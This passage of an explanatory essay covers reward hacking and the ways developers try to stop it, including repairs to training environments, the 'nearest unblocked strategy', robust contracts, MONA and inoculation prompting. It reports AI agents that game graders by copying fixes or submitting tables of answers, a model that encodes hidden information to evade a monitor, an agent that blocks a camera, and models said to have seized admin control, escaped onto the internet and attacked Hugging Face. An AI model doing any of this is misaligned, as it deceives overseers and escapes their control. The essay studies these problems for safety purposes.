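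With that escape closed, the agents played much as the researchers had hoped. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building forts. After 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the area. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy, but after around 380 million games the seekers started surfing on boxes. Hiders also learned to push ramps out through the new walls. A long period without new exploits after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the repair has worked.

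General Reasoning had similar trouble with language models while training Avalon-M1-Mini. In a set of coding tasks called OpenSWE, agents had to fix bugs in real software projects, but the files they received included each project's later history, which contained the fix. After the company removed the history, an audit by Zarov and colleagues found that in 24 of 66 sessions the agent had fetched the project or the fix from GitHub, the website where the code was published. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others scored 0.05.

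Blocking one way to copy an answer doesn't discourage a model from copying, as it might a pupil, because an answer copied another way still scores as well as before. The model's behavior depends on how the best remaining exploit compares with honest work. If honest attempts earn a reward of 0.05, almost any other way of getting the answer will score higher, so the company had to block every route, not just the most common one.

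The company couldn't disconnect the agents from the internet because some tasks require downloads, so it wrote rules that list what an agent may fetch and refuse everything else. Some permitted sites still had copies of the answer. For example, the public service that supplies packages for the programming language Go will also supply any later version of the project under repair, so the company had to block that project, and other people's copies of it, by name.

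In the other case, agents had to write a C compiler. Their workspace contained the test programs by design, and it also contained gcc, an existing C compiler, because other tools needed it. An agent could use gcc to find the right output for every test program, store the outputs in a table and submit the table as its compiler. General Reasoning had anticipated this, so it also graded each submission on disguised copies of the programs, with different variable names and spacing.

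One agent's table ignored names and spacing by reducing each program to its underlying sequence of symbols and using that to look up the answer. The table recognized all 518 disguised programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289. The company then made deeper changes that preserved each program's behavior, such as writing numbers in another form and adding redundant parentheses, and the table failed on 98.6 percent of the programs. A more sophisticated table might ignore those changes too, and Zarov and colleagues regard generating new programs for each submission as the complete fix.

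Blocking one route can also push agents toward a more damaging one. According to Rogero, OpenAI models spent over two months exploiting an internal software management system, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. The company withdrew the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face.

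### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky predicted this pattern and named it the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains it with an imaginary AI meant to make people happy. The AI plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, and they penalize every drug on a list. It then plans to invent a drug that isn't on the list. After further patches, it considers building a separate machine to give people heroin, paying humans to do it, and running advertisements to persuade people to take it voluntarily. Each new plan differs from the last by about as much as the newest penalty requires.

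The prediction depends on three conditions. The system has to be searching for whatever scores well, so that blocking a plan doesn't remove the reason for choosing it. There must also be too many possible plans for the designer to check. In tic-tac-toe, a designer can forbid the center square and be certain that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can be certain of having forbidden every chemical that makes people feel good. Finally, the designer must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess also has too many possibilities to check move by move, but its rules define checkmate, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

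The last condition explains why one of General Reasoning's two problems was easier to solve. A C program has a correct output, and gcc can supply it for any number of new programs. The company could therefore test for the ability it wanted, so it no longer mattered how an agent might disguise a table. The company had no similar way to test whether an agent had worked out a bug fix independently, because a copied fix and an original one can be identical.

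Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who argued that flaws are easier to confirm than to find, agreed in a comment on the article that maximizing something while penalizing a list of bad methods looks hopeless. So he didn't expect sensible people to build advanced systems that way, and he wondered whether he and Yudkowsky disagreed at all. Developers in 2026 were still patching one exploit at a time, at least as a first response, though they mostly patched environments rather than an AI's goals.

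### Enforcing the property

Arbital recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not. General Reasoning drew a related lesson from its audits, to enforce the property it wanted and not just remove the symptom.

The company's tasks for writing software from scratch are an example. After one team's "Rust" server turned out to be a Python program, the company deleted Python, but an agent could have used some other program the same way. So the company also defined what "from scratch in Rust" means for a finished program and checked each program against that definition when it was built. The program may use only approved libraries and may not contain any function that starts another program. The build takes place offline, with tools that the company has compared with the originals. In the C compiler task, whatever the compiler produces may not start other programs either, so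 the work can't be passed on to gcc.

A rule of this kind covers exploits that nobody has thought of, including borrowing from software that doesn't exist yet. Writing it still takes a lot of foresight. The designers didn't have to guess which program an agent would borrow, but they had to know every way a Rust program can run outside code. OCaml needed separate rules because it has no setting that bans unsafe code.

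Strict rules can also punish honest work. General Reasoning repaired 23 environments in which its protections had rejected honest programs or the software had hidden results that agents should have seen. It also decided against a rule to stop grading whenever the protective barrier around a program failed, because an agent could have broken the barrier on purpose to turn every bad grade into a technical error.

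### Judging purpose

Tax authorities have long dealt with nearest unblocked strategies. When a legislature closes a loophole, tax advisers look for an arrangement that falls just outside the new wording. Many countries therefore have a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets a court disregard an arrangement that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose.

American courts did something similar long before Congress wrote such a principle into the tax code. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She created a new company, moved the shares into it and dissolved it within a week. Every step matched the statute's definition of a corporate reorganization. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose and the statute was meant for real reorganizations.

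To apply such a rule, a judge has to know what the law was for, which is hard if the legislature never decided, and has to see the whole arrangement, since each step may look ordinary by itself. To protect honest taxpayers, Britain's rule, introduced in 2013, applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Courts can spend months on one case, and the possibility of losing discourages many people from trying such arrangements.

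An overseer could instruct a model to judge whether each session served the task's purpose. Kezendirane's broad instructions came close to this, but Gemini still excused the agent that padded its list with unnecessary orders.

Deterrence also works differently in training. People may avoid a scheme because they fear disgrace or dislike uncertainty, but training responds to average scores. Suppose an exploit earns $s$, honest work earns $h$, and the judge catches a fraction $q$ of exploits and gives them zero. The exploit still pays better on average if $(1-q)s > h$, so the judge has to catch at least

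$$q = 1 - \frac{h}{s}$$

For the table of compiler outputs, the required detection rate is $1 - 289/1{,}247$, or 77 percent. For the sessions that fetched a fix from GitHub, it is 91 percent if those agents would otherwise have scored 0.05. A penalty for getting caught lowers the required rate. If a detected download scored $-0.58$ instead of 0, catching 46 percent would be enough. But each false alarm would then do more harm, and training would still favor the exploits the judge was worst at recognizing.

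### Repairs that reject correct work

Developers also ask language models to write new tests that block a known exploit. A useful test must fail on the exploit and pass on a correct solution, and the second requirement is harder to meet than it sounds.

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 11 coding tasks whose existing tests seemed too weak, then ran each test on the task's reference solution. The reference solutions passed 40 of the 111 tests and failed 65, and the other six gave no clear result. So 61.9 percent of the tests with a clear result rejected a correct solution. Some tests had simple programming errors, such as loading a file from the wrong place. One required the opposite of the behavior described in the software's documentation.

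Newer models may well do better, but an unchecked test of this kind could do more damage than the exploit it was meant to stop. If it becomes part of the grader, correct solutions score zero and training can reinforce only incorrect ones.

Approval by another model was not a reliable check on the new tests. In one version of the experiment, a model acting as judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran the tests on the reference solutions and the exploits, he found that only one task was fully repaired. Across four versions, the judge marked a test as able to block an exploit 92 times. Of the 61 judgments that could be checked by running the code, 31 were right.

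Results were much better when a test counted only if it passed on the reference and failed on the exploit. Using this rule, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches identified in one coding model's training data. For the other 34, no test met both conditions.

Even a verified test may block only the patch that inspired it, though there is some evidence that such tests also catch other wrong patches. Rajan wrote tests to catch 12 wrong patches on eight tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE, then ran them on all 437 passing patches that various models had submitted for those tasks. The tests rejected 31, including the original 12. Nobody has reviewed the other 19, so they could be similar mistakes or good solutions that differ from the reference, like the legitimate programs that the repaired KernelBench grader rejected.

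### Paying a share of the output

All these repairs start from an exploit that somebody has seen. Economists have asked whether an overseer can choose a reward that works tolerably well even if the worker has options the overseer never imagined. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) showed that this is possible in one important case.

In Carroll's model, an employer (the "principal") hires a worker (the "agent") and sees only the worker's output, not the actions that produced it. Pay can depend on output but can't be negative. The employer knows some of the actions open to the worker but assumes there may be others, and has no idea how likely they are. So the employer judges each pay scheme by its worst possible result.

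Suppose the employer knows of one method that produces output worth 100 and costs the worker 25 in effort. The employer offers a fixed share $\alpha$ of the output. With the known method, the worker would be left with $100\alpha - 25$. The worker may secretly have another method, with average output $y$ and cost $c$, but will use it only if it is at least as rewarding:

$$\alpha y - c \ge 100\alpha - 25$$

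Since effort can't cost less than nothing, the worker's pay $\alpha y$ must also be at least $100\alpha - 25$. The employer keeps the remaining share, $(1-\alpha)y$, which is always $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the worker's pay. The employer therefore gets at least

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,(100\alpha - 25) = 125 - 100\alpha - \frac{25}{\alpha}$$

whatever the worker does. With a half share, the worker must receive at least 25, and the employer gets the same amount as the worker, so the employer also gets at least 25. The table shows that other shares guarantee less.

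| Worker's share | Worker's gain from the known method | Employer's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 55 | 13.8 |

In general, if the known method produces $Y$ at a cost of $C$, the best share is $\sqrt{C/Y}$ and the guarantee is $(\sqrt{Y} - \sqrt{C})^2$. Here the guarantee is $(\sqrt{100} - \sqrt{25})^2 = 25$. The employer would receive 50 if the worker used the known method. In the worst case, a worker on a half share would prefer a hidden method that takes no effort and produces barely more than 50.

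Carroll also proved that no other pay scheme, however complicated, gives a better guarantee than the best fixed share. A scheme designed around known actions can go wrong. Suppose the employer pays 26 if output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise. The known method leaves the worker with 1, and the employer expects to keep 74. But the worker might have an effortless gamble that reaches 100 slightly more than once in 26 tries and otherwise produces nothing. Its average pay is a little more than 1, so the worker prefers it, and the employer's average profit falls to about 2.8.

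Other economic models cover unawareness, in which some possibilities never occur to a person. An employer unaware of the gamble would have no reason to prefer the fixed share and would probably choose the bonus. In some of these models, the better-informed agent also decides which options to reveal. Carroll's employer has an advantage over an unaware one, because suspecting that unknown actions exist is enough to choose a safer contract.

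An employer can do better by choosing the share at random. No single set of hidden actions is the worst case for every contract, because for any particular set, some contract beats Carroll's guarantee. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that choosing randomly among fixed shares gives a strictly higher guarantee whenever the best single contract pays the worker a positive share. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* adds that the improvement can be arbitrarily large, and that the contracts in the mix should still be fixed shares.

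The guarantee holds only if the employer pays for the real output. The proof relies on the employer's profit being a fixed multiple of the worker's pay, so anything that enriches the worker also enriches the employer. If the employer can measure only a proxy and pays half of that, a worker who finds an effortless way to make the proxy read 200 while producing nothing collects 100, and the employer loses 100. The worker still has a minimum gain, but it no longer ensures a minimum profit for the employer.

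A fixed share can still remove some reasons to game a proxy. Under the eight-minute target, changing a recorded response time from 8:30 to 7:59 turned a failure into a success. An ambulance service paid by the minute saved would gain little from that change, but it could gain by changing 8:30 to 4:00. Carroll also notes that the model doesn't suit cases where the worker could get large private benefits from bad actions, such as stealing all the output.

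For machines, nearly all of the difficulty is in measurement. An AI system in training has little or nothing like a worker's dislike of effort, and the developer doesn't lose money by awarding points. If the cost in Carroll's formula is zero, the guarantee rises to the full 100. A developer who could score the real output would have little to fear from unknown actions, since the system would choose one only if it produced at least as much. This is roughly the case in Go, where the score records who won.

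### Rewarding single steps

When developers can't measure the real outcome, they can also stop rewarding outcomes and instead reward each step according to whether it looks sensible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method of this type called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Many exploits need some preparation. For the NetHack agent, eating the yellow mold was worth nothing by itself. The agent learned to do it because ordinary training gives an early step credit for the rewards that follow. If $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, training judges that step by

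$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces all the later rewards with a single number:

$$r_i + a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. An agent trained this way can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer recognizes in advance.

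Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns points for passing its own tests. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but can't tell whether they are thorough, so thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9. The program that follows earns 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the rewards from both steps, so trivial tests win by 1.9 to 1.5, ignoring any discount. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.9 earned there, so it gives the agent no reason to make the tests trivial, even if the overseer doesn't know that the trick exists.

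MONA doesn't make such an agent prefer thorough tests either. If thorough and less thorough tests get the same approval, the agent's choice depends on the habits it had before training. This is one reason better approval improves the results.

Farquhar and colleagues tried a real version of this task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too simple, then programs that passed them without solving the full problem. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps. The researchers had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected what it tried.

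In another experiment, the model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them using only the rewritten version. The researchers used made-up data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while the difference between income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing to penalize.

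The model hid the applicant's nationality in its tone. One application came from a teacher who earned \$61,468 a year and spent \$61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, the model wrote of a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the teacher had very little disposable income. A dishonest loan officer could do the same but would need to agree on the code with a colleague, whereas training had taught the model both to write the code and to read it. With MONA, changing the nationality made no real difference to the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

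In the last experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a grid. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. When trained to look only one step ahead, with accurate approval, the agent did the job properly. As the researchers let it take more future rewards into account, it eventually learned to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the job at all, but it still succeeded without cheating when it looked a moderate distance ahead.

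The approval must not depend on real results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers calculated the approval by giving each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The copy wasn't in training, so it couldn't learn a code, but the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced it, and nationality affected the decisions again. Basing approval on outcomes had restored the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

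MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still have written a program that contained the expected answers. It could also learn to describe a bad step so that the overseer approves of it. A developer therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge reliably, and a long program submitted all at once may be too large. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, so the experiments don't show how well this would work for current agents, which may take hundreds of steps.

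An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts didn't see the point of it. An agent can still do better than people if people recognize good steps more easily than they think of them. But MONA would prevent the more surprising discoveries along with the exploits, and in early 2025 its developers advised against using it on the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring first, and thought MONA might become worthwhile once systems could find plans that people can't evaluate.

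Under Carroll's contract, the worker can do anything, but the overseer needs an accurate measure of the result. MONA can work with a poor measure of the result, but the overseer must be able to tell whether each step is reasonable. Measuring the result is easier for a program that has to run fast, while judging the steps may be easier for a plan to reorganize a hospital, since the consequences could take years to appear.

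If a developer can do neither well, some exploits will get through and training will reinforce them. Rogero describes a way to limit the damage, called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Anthropic had found that models which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. If the model has permission, it no longer learns to disobey by using an exploit, and the developer still finds out where the grader is weak. This method doesn't require a list of exploits, but it doesn't repair the reward. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, and later experiments have found cases where the bad behavior returns.
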